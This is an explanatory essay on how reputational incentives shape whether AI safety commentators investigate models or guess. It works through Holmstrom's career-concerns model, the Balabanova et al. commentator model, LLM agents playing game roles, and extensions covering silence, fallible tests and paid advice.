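# How reputation affects whether experts investigate AI safety or guess

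## What commentators on AI safety stand to gain and lose

Most people who use artificial intelligence, invest in it or make laws about it cannot test a model themselves. They rely on *commentators*, meaning anyone whose public judgements on AI safety other people use, including academics, journalists, outside evaluators, forecasters and company employees. Economists have studied for decades how concern for reputation affects such experts, and researchers have recently applied the same tools to AI. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models journalists and other opinion leaders as people with their own interests, who may investigate a developer's conduct or save themselves the effort.

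A university researcher who studies language models might get a call from a reporter asking whether a company's new model is safe to release. The researcher can ask for three weeks to run tests, answer on the phone from her general impressions of the company and its earlier models, or decline to answer. Three weeks is realistic, since METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do on their own, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025.

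If she runs the tests, her answer is an *informed recommendation*, a public judgement that a commentator gives after investigating. The cost of investigating (c_I) includes her time, the price of access to the model, and the paper she does not write in those three weeks. If she answers on the phone instead, she gives an *uninformed recommendation*, or guess. The terms refer to whether she investigated, so either kind of recommendation can be right or wrong. Someone who has followed the field for ten years may guess rather well, and when her guess is right, she gets the same credit as a colleague who ran the tests. Whether testing is worthwhile for her therefore depends partly on the chance that her guess is wrong (p_w).

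A commentator gains a reputational benefit (b_I) if her verdict proves correct, such as another call from the reporter or an invitation from a parliamentary committee, and bears a reputational cost (c_w) if it proves wrong. Both depend on the chance of being checked (r), which is the probability that the truth becomes known while it still matters to her career. If events settle the question in 2050 and she retires in 2040, the answer comes too late to affect her career. The last quantity is the audience share (y), the fraction of users who act on commentators' recommendations. If hardly anyone does, she gains little from being right, even though she has spent the three weeks.

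### Reputation as a belief about ability

Economists use "reputation" to mean what others believe about a person's ability. Future pay and standing depend on reputation, which gives people a motive to act in ways that make them seem able. Economists call this motive "career concerns." In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999) analyzed how it affects a manager's behavior.

In his model, a manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. At the start, neither they nor the manager knows how talented he is, and no contract ties his pay to his results. Employers pay him in advance what they expect him to produce. He has a reason to exert himself only if he has more years of work ahead, because a good result now raises everyone's estimate of his talent and therefore his wage next year.

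Employers update their estimate of a manager's talent by averaging it with his latest result, giving more weight to whichever they trust more. They know little about him early in his career, so one result changes the estimate a lot, but after twenty years another result barely changes it. He therefore works hardest at the start, and if his talent never changes, his effort falls towards zero. His early hard work doesn't mislead employers, because they expect it of newcomers and allow for it. But if he eased off, they would take the weaker result as a sign of weaker talent. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on the award to Holmstrom and Oliver Hart, people at the start of their careers may work excessively hard, while older people tend to slack off.

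Holmstrom was responding to the economist Eugene Fama, who argued in 1980 that managers' concern for their reputations would often make explicit incentive contracts unnecessary. Holmstrom found that this was true only under narrow conditions. Managers' talent has to keep changing, so that there is always something new to learn about it, and managers have to care about future income as much as present income. Otherwise, reputation can produce too little effort or too much. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected mathematical errors in Holmstrom's paper and reported that its results remain qualitatively the same. As empirical support, Holmstrom offered only casual observation and one study of productivity by age, whose evidence he called not overwhelmingly strong.

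Holmstrom's model applies fairly well to commentators, with investigation in place of effort and good judgement in place of talent. An audience that hears "the model is safe" can't see how much work went into the verdict. If the analogy holds, a doctoral student has more to gain from a correct call than a professor whose standing is settled. Holmstrom's most important finding for AI safety is that reputation motivates people better when others observe their results accurately. Less accurate observation delays the reward, so people who discount the future put in less work.

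### What a guess is worth

An expected payoff is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a researcher gains 10 points for being right, loses 6 for being wrong, and loses 5 for spending three weeks on testing, and that her guesses are wrong three times in ten. A guess is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2 points. Testing, if it always leads to the right answer, is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points, and silence is worth nothing. Guessing is worth slightly more than testing, so she guesses, and it is neither foolish nor lazy of her to do so.

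If her guesses were wrong half the time, a guess would be worth only 2 points, so she would do the tests. Investigating is worthwhile when the effort is a smaller loss to the expert than the mistakes it prevents. Balabanova and colleagues state this condition exactly.

These sums hold only if the truth always comes out. If it comes out only half the time, and she neither gains nor loses when it doesn't, testing is worth 5 − 5 = 0 points, because she always loses 5 points for the three weeks of work but gets the credit only half the time. Even the guess that is wrong half the time is worth more, at 1 point. So when the truth comes out half as often, a researcher who would have tested the model guesses instead, though neither her competence nor the model has changed.

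### Equilibrium, and how habits spread

Commentators' choices depend on each other, and the standard tool for analysing such choices is the Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the usual definition, in which each player has a strategy and none can do better by changing it alone. An equilibrium may still be bad for everyone who depends on it. If the payoffs favour guessing and every researcher guesses, one who instead spends three weeks on tests ends up worse off, even if the public wanted her to run them.

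People probably don't do these calculations before they pick up the phone, and evolutionary game theory doesn't assume that they do. Biologists developed the theory to explain animal behaviour, but it can also describe how beliefs and norms change. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common and those with below-average payoffs become rarer, and the change is faster when the gap is wide.

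In one version of Balabanova and colleagues' model, a person compares her payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer, and is more likely to copy the peer the more the peer's payoff exceeds her own. In most of their simulations with finite populations, she copies a peer whose payoff is 3 points higher about 57 per cent of the time, and a peer with the same payoff half the time. People also occasionally switch strategy at random. A strategy with a low payoff can therefore survive for a while by luck. By this account, a young journalist who sees colleagues get ahead by giving quick quotes will start doing the same, without working out whether it is the best strategy.

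The theory assumes that people copy success in this way, but the evidence is less certain. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, note that earlier experiments had found conflicting results. They had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. Everyone played 50 rounds against four neighbours. Eighty players could see what their neighbours had earned, and 64 could see only what their neighbours had done. Cooperation fell from about half to roughly 30 per cent in both groups, but the players who saw earnings did copy more successful neighbours, especially when the difference in earnings was larger. This gives some support to the copying rule, but these players saw success as a number on a screen after every round, and success in a career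 is much harder to judge.

### Why AI safety is an unusual place to earn a reputation

Someone who judges the safety of an AI model seldom gets the prompt, repeated feedback that a weather forecaster gets. The forecaster and her audience learn the next day whether it rained, and after hundreds of forecasts people can tell good forecasters from bad ones.

Some of these harms are rare. Suppose the researcher says that a model has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a serious accident within a year, and a colleague says it is perfectly safe. A year without an accident makes the colleague look right, but it is almost no evidence of which of them has better judgement, because the researcher also thought it by far the most likely outcome. Other harms come late, after the people who predicted or dismissed them have moved on. And when something does go wrong, the parties may disagree about whether the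 model, the company or the user was at fault, so both sides can claim they were right. Some questions may not have an answer yet, however long the tests run.

If a company takes a researcher's warning seriously, delays the release and repairs the fault, the accident that would have proved her right never happens, and sceptics can say that she exaggerated. This also protects commentators who give baseless warnings, because an audience that sees no accident cannot tell whether the warning prevented one or was never needed.

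Commentators also stand to gain or lose access to evidence, much of which is held by the AI companies and available to outsiders only with their cooperation. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model, a view of its raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. A professor with an ordinary subscription gets none of this. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published text. METR disclosed these terms in a notice, and its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same one. The notices show that someone who has investigated thoroughly may still not be free to say what she found. They are not evidence that OpenAI softened anything, and because METR disclosed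 the terms, readers can take them into account.

METR does most of its evaluations together with the company that built the model. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven evaluations from September 2024 to November 2025, and METR did eight of them in partnership with a developer. The three without company involvement concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Evaluators can't get all the evidence they need by downloading a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents, for example, and for those an evaluator depends on what the developer discloses. Balabanova and colleagues find that the cost of investigating is a key parameter in their results, and they recommend that developers and regulators be more open about themselves as well as about their AI systems.

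### Declining to answer

The commentators in Balabanova and colleagues' model must either investigate or guess. Real commentators can also stay silent, and the second half of Holmstrom's paper gives a reason why they might.

There the manager chooses investments, and each one also tests his judgement. Suppose he has an even chance of being talented, and that talented managers succeed eight times in ten and others four times in ten. If his project succeeds, observers should raise the probability that he is talented from 50 to 67 per cent. If it fails, they should lower it to 25 per cent. Projects succeed 60 per cent of the time, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent on average, and he risks his reputation for no expected gain. A manager who dislikes risk will report that he found no project worth proposing, and his employer cannot prove otherwise.

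A researcher who tells a reporter "I'd rather not comment" may be making the same calculation as Holmstrom's manager. Holmstrom adds that such a manager, if he must invest, prefers projects that can fail for reasons outside his control. A verdict with enough qualifications offers a commentator similar protection. When the manager cannot prove what he knows about a project, even one who is indifferent to risk becomes too cautious in Holmstrom's example, and in the only equilibrium nobody invests. An evaluator who has tested a model but is not allowed to publish the results is in a somewhat similar position.

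Holmstrom also saw reasons why the incentive to stay silent might be weaker than this. A person who believes that others underrate her will welcome a test. Gambling is also attractive when rewards rise steeply at the very top, and a little-known commentator with little reputation to lose may do best by making a bold guess. Willingness to be tested can also become a sign of ability, in which case declining is worth less than the zero assigned to it in the earlier calculation.

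Readers of a news story usually cannot tell whether an expert's verdict rests on three weeks of tests or a few seconds' thought. The story also may not mention anyone who declined to comment. If careful researchers decline more often than careless ones, the experts quoted will be less careful, on average, than the experts the reporter called.

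## The 2025 model of commentators who investigate or guess

Balabanova and colleagues posted their model of commentators who investigate or guess as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published it online on 30 April 2026. A commentator's choice in the model depends on five numbers, so one can work out exactly when investigating is better than guessing and which assumptions that result depends on.

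### The four groups

The commentators are one of four populations in the model. Developers choose whether to make their product safe, which costs extra. Regulators choose whether to enforce the safety rules, which also costs something. Users choose whether to trust the commentators. Trusting users follow a commentator's recommendation for or against a product, while distrustful users avoid AI altogether.

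The model has two versions. In the first, commentators report on developers. In the second, they report on regulators, and a trusting user adopts AI if the commentator says the regulator is doing its job.

Balabanova and colleagues chose the payoffs for illustration. A user gains 4 points from a safe product. He gains 0.8 from an unsafe one in most runs and loses 0.4 in others. A developer earns 4 points when a user adopts its product, loses 0.5 if it makes the product safe, and is fined 1.5 if a regulator catches it selling an unsafe one. The regulator also earns 4 points when a user adopts AI. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) suggest that these points could come from taxes on AI sales in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, a companion study without commentators. Enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 points in some runs and by 5 in others.

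### When investigating pays

In the model, a commentator who investigates is always right. She earns the reputational benefit b_I from the fraction y of users who act on recommendations, and she pays the cost of investigating c_I however many of them there are. Her payoff is

y·b_I − c_I

A commentator who guesses saves that cost. With probability 1 − p_w her guess is right and she earns b_I, and with probability p_w it is wrong and she loses c_w. Her payoff is

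y·[(1 − p_w)·b_I − p_w·c_w]

which multiplies out to

y·b_I − y·p_w·(b_I + c_w)

Both payoffs contain y·b_I, so it drops out when one subtracts the second from the first. Investigating is better when

y·p_w·(b_I + c_w) > c_I

A commentator who guesses wrong misses the reward for being right, b_I, and also takes the penalty, c_w. She therefore has b_I + c_w at stake, and p_w is the chance that she loses it if she doesn't investigate.

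One sentence of the preprint describes p_w as the chance that a guess is right, but the payoff tables and equations use it as the chance that a guess is wrong. Anyone who puts new numbers into the condition has to use the second definition, because the first would imply that commentators investigate more as their guesses improve, which makes no sense. The preprint's main results are unaffected because they use a value of 0.5, where both definitions give the same result.

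Suppose that every user acts on recommendations (y = 1), that a guess is no better than a coin toss (p_w = 0.5) and that a wrong verdict costs 1 point (c_w = 1). If investigating costs half a point, the condition is 0.5 × (b_I + 1) > 0.5, which any positive reward satisfies. If it costs 5 points, the condition is 0.5 × (b_I + 1) > 5, so the reward has to exceed 9. Balabanova and colleagues call the higher cost less realistic, but they use it for their main figures because it makes accurate reporting harder.

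The threshold is less sharp in the model's finite populations, where people copy peers who do better. At a reward of 10, investigating earns half a point more than guessing, so a guesser who compares herself with an investigator copies her only about 51 per cent of the time. Investigating can prevail in such a population, but it may take a long time.

The condition also requires that enough users act on recommendations. With a reward of 4, a penalty of 1, coin-toss guesses and an investigation cost of 0.5, it becomes 2.5 × y > 0.5, so investigating is worthwhile only if more than one user in five acts on recommendations. Users in the model trust or distrust commentators as a group, so they cannot favour the careful ones. A commentator who guesses may make users slightly less willing to trust any commentator, but she bears almost none of that loss herself.

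The condition contains b_I and c_w only as a sum, so an extra point of reward has the same effect as an extra point of penalty. This equivalence depends on the rule that everyone must comment. Under that rule, a profession could get its members to investigate by praising those who are right or by shaming those who are wrong, whichever is easier.

### Good guessers and careless ones

Suppose the reward is 4, the penalty is 1, the investigation cost is 0.5, and the commentator's guesses are wrong one time in twenty (p_w = 0.05). A guess is then worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 1 = 3.75 points on average, and an investigation is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so she guesses. She would investigate if her guesses were wrong more than one time in ten (p_w > 0.1).

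By this reasoning, people with the best judgement stop investigating first. A newcomer whose guesses are no better than a coin toss gains 2 points by investigating, while a veteran with the same rewards loses a quarter of a point.

This isn't obviously bad. The veteran's audience hears the truth 19 times out of 20, and she can spend the three weeks on other work. Developers also still have a reason to make safe products, even though nobody investigates. If every commentator guesses as well as she does, a safe product wins approval 95 per cent of the time and earns its developer an average of 0.95 × 4 − 0.5 = 3.3 points. An unsafe product wins approval 5 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.2.

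With the same payoffs and no enforcement, unsafe products become more profitable only when guesses are wrong more than about 44 per cent of the time. The problem arises when guesses are that poor and investigating also deducts too many points to be worthwhile. With a reward of 4 and a penalty of 1, commentators who guess by tossing a coin will keep doing so if an investigation deducts more than 2.5 points.

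This assumes that a guess is equally likely to be wrong about a safe product and an unsafe one. Experts' guesses about AI are probably wrong more often about one kind than the other. If 95 AI models in 100 are harmless, a commentator who calls every model harmless is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but she misses every dangerous one. Her record looks the same as the veteran's, and developers needn't worry that she will call their models dangerous.

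### Commentators who report on developers

Balabanova and colleagues first ran the model with commentators who always investigate. When these commentators reported on developers, users came to trust them, developers made safe products and regulators stopped enforcing the rules.

The payoffs explain the result. A safe developer sells its product and earns 3.5 points. An unsafe one earns nothing, because the commentator exposes it and no trusting user adopts its product. A regulator that enforces the rules pays for inspections but never finds an unsafe product in use, so it does better by not enforcing them. Balabanova and colleagues call the commentator's influence "soft" regulation, which might substitute for law in the many places without AI regulation. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) follows up on this idea.

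In the next version of the model, the commentators chose for themselves whether to investigate or guess. When both the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong were low, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. When the incentives were strong enough, commentators investigated and developers could not ignore safety.

The collapse is serious because regulators have already stopped enforcing. If all commentators toss coins, safe and unsafe products each win approval half the time. A safe product then earns its developer 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points on average, while an unsafe product earns 2 without enforcement. With enforcement, the unsafe product would earn only 1.25, so enforcement alone would make safety the better choice again.

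Whether regulators come back depends on what they gain. In these runs, a regulator earns 1 point for catching an unsafe developer, loses 0.5 points by enforcing the rules, and loses nothing by punishing the developer. Even if every product is unsafe, trusting users adopt only the half that commentators wrongly approve, so the regulator expects to gain 0.5 points and lose 0.5, which means it only breaks even when the public needs it most. A larger reward would bring regulators back, but only while there were unsafe developers left to catch.

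Users in these runs never stop trusting commentators, however bad the reporting gets, because even an unsafe product benefits them. Balabanova and colleagues call such users naive. If an unsafe product instead loses the user 0.4 points, users can stop trusting commentators. In that case, if commentators guess by coin toss, users do better to avoid AI altogether when fewer than one product in eleven is safe.

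Once users have left, the other groups have no reason to improve. Investigating takes a commentator as much work as before and brings her no benefit, and a developer who makes a safe product has nobody to sell it to. Balabanova and colleagues show that this state is stable whenever unsafe AI harms users on balance. Their stability table shows that the opposite state, where all commentators investigate, all users trust them and all products are safe, can be stable under the same conditions if investigating takes little enough work. Two societies with identical incentives could therefore end up in opposite states because one started with more trust.

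### Commentators who report on regulators

In the second version, users learn from commentators whether the regulator enforces the rules, but nothing about individual products. A developer's sales no longer depend on whether its product is safe, so only the fine gives it a reason to spend on safety. If the regulator enforces the rules, a safe developer earns 3.5 points and an unsafe one earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

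The regulator now has its own reputation to protect. If commentators always investigate, a lax regulator scares users away and earns nothing, whereas one that enforces the rules earns 4 points from adoption and loses 0.5 to enforcement, for a total of 3.5. Users trust, developers comply and regulators enforce over a wide range of conditions. The main exception occurs when even unsafe AI benefits users a little and enforcement takes away 5 points, more than the regulator earns from adoption.

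If commentators guess at random instead of investigating, strict and lax regulators receive good reports equally often. Enforcement then no longer attracts users, so regulators stop spending money on it. Developers no longer risk fines or lost sales, so they stop paying for safety.

Commentators who watch developers can therefore do much of a regulator's work, while those who watch regulators only make sure that the regulators do it. A commentator has the same incentives in both versions of the model, since the condition for investigating doesn't depend on whom she investigates. In practice, getting a company's internal test results would seldom take the same effort as getting a regulator's inspection records.

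Balabanova and colleagues also prove that in the first version, if unsafe AI gives users some benefit but less than safe AI does, every steady state has at least one of the four groups in which everyone makes the same choice. The model leaves out differences among commentators in skill, access and how much a mistake would harm them. Because of these differences, some real commentators probably investigate while others guess.

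### Language models in the four roles

Balabanova and colleagues also had AI systems play the game. They gave the four roles to copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in separate runs, to copies of Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The AI commentators investigated whenever the reward for being right was high enough. When the reward was zero, a larger penalty for being wrong made them investigate more. GPT-4o investigated more often than Mistral Large in both versions. Users always adopted AI, as expected when even an unsafe product benefits them. When commentators reported on developers, regulators did not enforce and developers mostly made safe products, as the theory predicted. When commentators reported on regulators, the regulators still mostly did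 not enforce, although the theory predicted enforcement.

These runs provide little evidence about how people respond to reputation. The prompt listed all sixteen combinations of choices with the payoff to each player, 64 numbers in total. In the sample prompt that Balabanova and colleagues print, the commentator gets −5 in all eight cases where she investigates and 0 in all eight where she guesses. A system that can compare two numbers will guess. Its choice shows that it read the table correctly, but not how it would act if it had to work out the value of its own reputation.

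The players faced no uncertainty either. Balabanova and colleagues had already averaged the chance of a wrong guess into the payoffs, so an AI commentator never risked making a mistake that others might discover. The game also lasted only one round, so reputation was just a number in a list. The prompt used the neutral labels "Option A" and "Option B", but the players read in its introduction that commentators could incur "a high cost" for accuracy or risk being inaccurate. That wording may have influenced them independently of the numbers.

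Buscemi and colleagues found that the choice of language model and the number of rounds made a large difference. In their game, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. In a single round, this made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, but with Mistral Large, users were mostly distrustful, developers unsafe and regulators lax. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first, then less and less. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and recovered after a few rounds. Buscemi and colleagues compare using a different language model to using a different group of people in an experiment. They also hypothesize that the models mix the stated payoffs with opinions about regulation from their training data.

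Even if the AI players had behaved exactly like people, they might have done so for different reasons. Han, who also co-authored the commentator model, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that similar behaviour does not show that humans and AI systems think alike. Two players who make the same choice for different reasons may choose differently once the incentives change, and one would want such simulations to predict the effects of those changes.

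### Investigations that can be wrong

The model assumes that investigating always reveals the truth. It also assumes that the truth comes out at once, although for many questions about AI it may come late or never. The first assumption is easy to relax. Let q be the chance that an investigation reaches the wrong verdict, for instance because the tests missed a dangerous behaviour. An informed recommendation is then worth

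y·[(1 − q)·b_I − q·c_w] − c_I

and investigating beats guessing when

y·(p_w − q)·(b_I + c_w) > c_I

This extends the condition of Balabanova and colleagues, which is the case q = 0. Whether the commentator investigates now depends on the difference between her error rates with and without the tests. With a reward of 4, a penalty of 1, a full audience and an investigation cost of 0.5, the tests have to lower her error rate by more than 10 percentage points. A veteran who is wrong 20 per cent of the time would not run tests that are wrong 12 per cent of the time, even though they would prevent two of every five mistakes.

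Tests for dangerous behaviour in AI are still immature, so a commentator may have a good excuse for not running them. Better tests would lower q and make investigating more attractive, even if costs and rewards stayed the same. Cheaper access to models would also help by lowering c_I.

### Guesses that improve as products get safer

In the model, the chance that a guess is wrong, p_w, stays the same whatever developers do. If guessers instead approved every product, they would be wrong only when a product was unsafe, so p_w would equal the share of unsafe products. As developers made more of their products safe, guessers would be wrong less often without having learned anything.

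With a reward of 4, a penalty of 1, an investigation cost of 0.5 and a full audience, investigating is better than approving everything only when more than 10 per cent of products are unsafe. But when too few commentators investigate, developers can sell unsafe products with little risk of exposure. Leaving regulators aside, a safe product costs half a point more to make, and an unsafe one loses 4 points in sales if a commentator investigates it. Developers therefore make unsafe products when fewer than one commentator in eight investigates.

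Neither group can settle on a single strategy. When more commentators investigate, products become safer, which makes investigating less rewarding, so fewer commentators do it. Products then become less safe, and investigating becomes worthwhile again. Under the copying rule for very large populations, the two groups circle around a mixture in which one commentator in eight investigates and nine products in ten are safe. The state in which every commentator investigates and every product is safe is no longer stable, because any commentator could gain half a point by approving products without investigating them.

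In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on the commentator model, describe a similar problem among users. They object that earlier models treated trust as a single decision to adopt AI. In their model, users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can pay to check its behaviour, and trust means checking less often. Some users check every time and stop using the product as soon as they find it unsafe. Others check until they have seen several safe rounds in a row and then check only occasionally. Over ten rounds, a user who relaxes after three safe ones and then checks one time in ten makes 3.7 checks on average instead of ten.

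When all developers are safe, a user who never checks does better than one who does, because she gets the same product without paying to check. Blind trust can therefore spread, and a developer whose users never check loses no sales by cutting corners. Only a penalty larger than the cost of safety then stops it. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely adopted AI lasts when penalties are that large and users can still afford to check at least occasionally.

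This makes the "soft" regulation in the commentator model look less secure. In that model, developers can remain safe without any enforcement because commentators never become complacent as long as the rewards stay the same. If developers' good behaviour makes careless approval look like good judgement, some enforcement may be needed to keep products safe while commentators are complacent. Bashir and colleagues' model has no separate commentators or regulators, so it doesn't test this combination directly.

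### Silence as a third choice

Han and colleagues suggest that future models should represent whether people and AI systems can withhold an answer when they are unsure. A simple way to add this option to the commentator model is to give a commentator who stays silent 0 points, with no cost, reward or penalty. The calculations below extend the model and do not appear in the work of Balabanova and colleagues.

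If the reward is 4, the cost of investigating is 5, a guess has a one-half chance of being wrong, and every user listens, then an investigation is worth 4 − 5 = −1 point. The penalty for being wrong doesn't change this, because investigators in the model are never wrong. A higher penalty lowers the value of a guess.

| Penalty for being wrong (c_w) | Value of guessing | Value of investigating | Value of silence | Best choice if she must comment | Best choice if she may stay silent |
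|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | Guess | Guess |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | Guess | Stay silent |
| 9 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 | Investigate | Stay silent |

In the original model, commentators guess when the penalty is 1 and investigate when it is 9, switching at 6. At a penalty of 9, they investigate because they lose 1 point by investigating and 2.5 by guessing. If they can decline to comment, they do so once the penalty exceeds 4, and no higher penalty makes them investigate.

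Investigating is better than silence only if

y·b_I > c_I

The penalty c_w does not appear in this condition, so rewards and penalties are no longer interchangeable, as they were when everyone had to comment. A higher penalty makes guessing less attractive, but only a higher reward, a larger audience or a lower cost of investigating can make investigating better than saying nothing.

If the reward is 6 instead of 4, investigating is worth 1 point, which makes it better than silence. Guessing is still better when the penalty is 1, because it is worth 2.5 points, but once the penalty exceeds 4, the commentator investigates. Penalties can thus improve the quality of commentary, provided that the reward for careful work already justifies the effort. Otherwise, they only reduce the amount of commentary.

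Silence may still be an improvement, because an audience may mistake a random guess for knowledge but at least knows when it hasn't heard a verdict. But silence also removes the threat of exposure that kept developers honest in the first version of the model. The original payoffs also don't determine how users would act without a recommendation.

The problem gets worse when investigations can be wrong. If the reward stays at 6 and investigators are wrong one time in ten, then at a penalty of 5, guessing is worth 0.5 points and investigating is worth −0.1. At a penalty of 7, guessing is worth −0.5, investigating −0.3 and silence 0. In this example, no penalty makes investigating the best choice, because any penalty high enough to make guessing worse than investigating also makes both worse than silence. With perfect tests, the same commentator would investigate at any penalty above 4.

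Silence may be worth less than 0 to a researcher if people hold it against her. Reporters might stop calling her if she declines too often, or readers might assume she has nothing to say. If she loses more than 1 point this way, then in the table's example she would rather investigate than stay silent, and a penalty of 9 would again lead her to do the tests. At a penalty of 1, the same pressure would make her guess instead.

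Some commentators must give a verdict. An evaluator under contract to assess a model must deliver a report, and an employee whose job is to approve releases must approve or reject them. The original model fits these people better than it fits a professor who is phoned for comment and can decline. But they can still refuse the contract or leave the job, and some will if careful work takes more effort than the rewards justify.

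A fee that is the same whatever the verdict can solve this problem when combined with a penalty. Suppose again that tests are perfect, the reward is 4 and the investigation cost is 5, and that the commentator now receives 2 points for delivering a verdict. At a penalty of 1, guessing is worth 3.5 points and investigating 1, so she guesses. At a penalty of 9, investigating is still worth 1 point, but guessing is worth −0.5 and silence 0, so she does the tests. The fee makes investigating better than staying silent, and the penalty makes it better than guessing. Most people who comment on AI safety in public receive no such fee, and many can decline to give a verdict.

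## When audiences choose between careful and careless sources

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, a 2025 conference paper, da Fonseca and colleagues model users who can tell careful sources from careless ones and choose between them. A careful source investigates and charges for its advice, while a careless one guesses and is free. The model has no regulators, so developers make safe products only if enough users pay for careful advice. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, by contrast, users cannot favour careful commentators over careless ones.

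Da Fonseca and colleagues give examples of bad publicity changing what companies do. In May 2024, Google's new AI search answers recommended adding glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. A tweet about it went viral, news outlets reported it, and Google improved the feature. After the Guardian reported in 2019 that Apple's contractors were listening to confidential Siri recordings, Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in. Anyone could see that the pizza advice was bad, but most safety problems in AI take more work to find, and that work needs funding.

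### What careful advice is worth to a user

In each round, one user meets one developer, whose product is either safe or unsafe. The user gains b_u by adopting a safe product and loses a larger amount, c_u, by adopting an unsafe one. He can adopt every product, adopt none, follow the careless source, or follow the careful source. The careless source is right half the time, while the careful source is right with probability q and charges him a price k.

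Let s be the share of developers whose products are safe. Following the careful source is then worth

q·s·b_u − (1 − q)·(1 − s)·c_u − k

The first term is his gain from safe products that the source correctly recommends, and the second is his loss from unsafe products that it recommends by mistake. For the careless source, q is one half and the price is zero, so following it is worth

½·s·b_u − ½·(1 − s)·c_u

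Subtracting the second payoff from the first shows that the careful source is better when

(q − ½)·(s·b_u + (1 − s)·c_u) > k

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the average amount at stake in a product, and q − ½ is how much more accurate the careful source is than a coin toss. Because an unsafe product harms a user more than a safe one helps, this extra accuracy is worth more when unsafe products are common.

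The careless source is a weak competitor, though, because a user who follows it adopts half of all products at random and gets exactly half the payoff of adopting everything. He would do better to adopt everything if that is worthwhile, and nothing otherwise. The careful source therefore has to beat both of these options, neither of which requires a source.

Suppose a user gains 2 points from a safe product and loses 4 from an unsafe one, and the careful source is right nine times in ten and charges 0.3 points. The table gives the user's average payoff per product.

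| Share of safe developers | Adopt nothing | Adopt everything | Follow the careless source | Follow the careful source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −2.8 | −1.4 | −0.26 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 1.39 |

When half of developers are safe, a user gains by paying for advice. When 95 per cent are safe, the careful source still beats the careless one, but the user does better to adopt everything, because the careful source would wrongly reject one safe product in ten and save him from an unsafe one less than one time in twenty. When only 20 per cent are safe, he can avoid AI without paying for advice.

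With these numbers, paying for investigation is the best choice only when between about 32 and 87 per cent of developers are safe. Demand for investigation is therefore highest when users are most unsure what to do, and it falls once most products are safe, even if investigation made them safe.

### How many readers keep developers honest

A developer earns b_c when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs it c_c. Users who adopt everything buy safe and unsafe products alike, and so do those who follow a coin toss. Only users who follow the careful source give a developer a reason to spend money on safety. A safe product wins a fraction q of them and an unsafe one wins 1 − q, so safety pays when

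(2q − 1)·b_c × (share of users following the careful source) > c_c

In Balabanova and colleagues' model, a developer gains 4 points from adoption and loses 0.5 by making its product safe. With those values, a source that is right nine times in ten needs to reach only 16 per cent of users to make safety worthwhile for the developer. The other 84 per cent can adopt everything and get safe products without paying for advice.

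This makes the arrangement fragile, because each reader would rather be one of those who don't pay. Once products are safe enough, readers drop their subscriptions, and they have no reason to stop at 16 per cent. One reader leaving barely changes how developers behave, but if many leave, developers start to cut corners.

### Cycles and collapse

Da Fonseca and colleagues simulated how users and developers change their habits by copying others who do better. In their standard case, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and a developer earns 0.4 from an adoption. Making a product safe costs 0.1, and the careful source charges 0.1 and is right nine times in ten. The simulations started with half of developers safe and users split equally among the four strategies. They measured cooperation as the average of the share of safe developers and the share of users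 who adopt.

Cooperation could be high, but it collapsed if the careful source was too inaccurate, its price rose above about 0.35, or the cost of safety rose above about 0.25. When either the price or the cost of safety was higher, the source had to be more accurate to sustain cooperation.

The limit on the cost of safety fits the payoffs, because even if every user followed the careful source, developers would gain from safety only if it cost less than 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The limit on the price is harder to explain. Careful advice is worth most to a user when two-thirds of developers are safe, because adopting everything and adopting nothing are then equally good. Even there, it is worth only (2q − 1)·b_u·c_u/(b_u + c_u), or about 0.21, so no user gains by paying more.

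Da Fonseca and colleagues don't explain why cooperation survived at higher prices. In their simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, the cause may be that users respond weakly to such small payoffs. A user copies someone who earns 0.1 more only about 52 per cent of the time, so some readers can keep using overpriced advice for a long time. In the calculations for very large populations, the average may include cooperation from before the readers left. In either case, 0.35 is a doubtful guide to what real readers would pay.

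Where cooperation survived, it often rose and fell in cycles. In a run where careful advice costs users 0.05 and safety costs developers 0.2, developers gain from making safe products only when more than 62.5 per cent of users follow the careful source. Above that share, products become safer. Once more than about 88 per cent of developers make safe products, users do better if they stop paying for advice and adopt everything. Developers then return to unsafe products, careful advice becomes worth its price again, and the cycle restarts.

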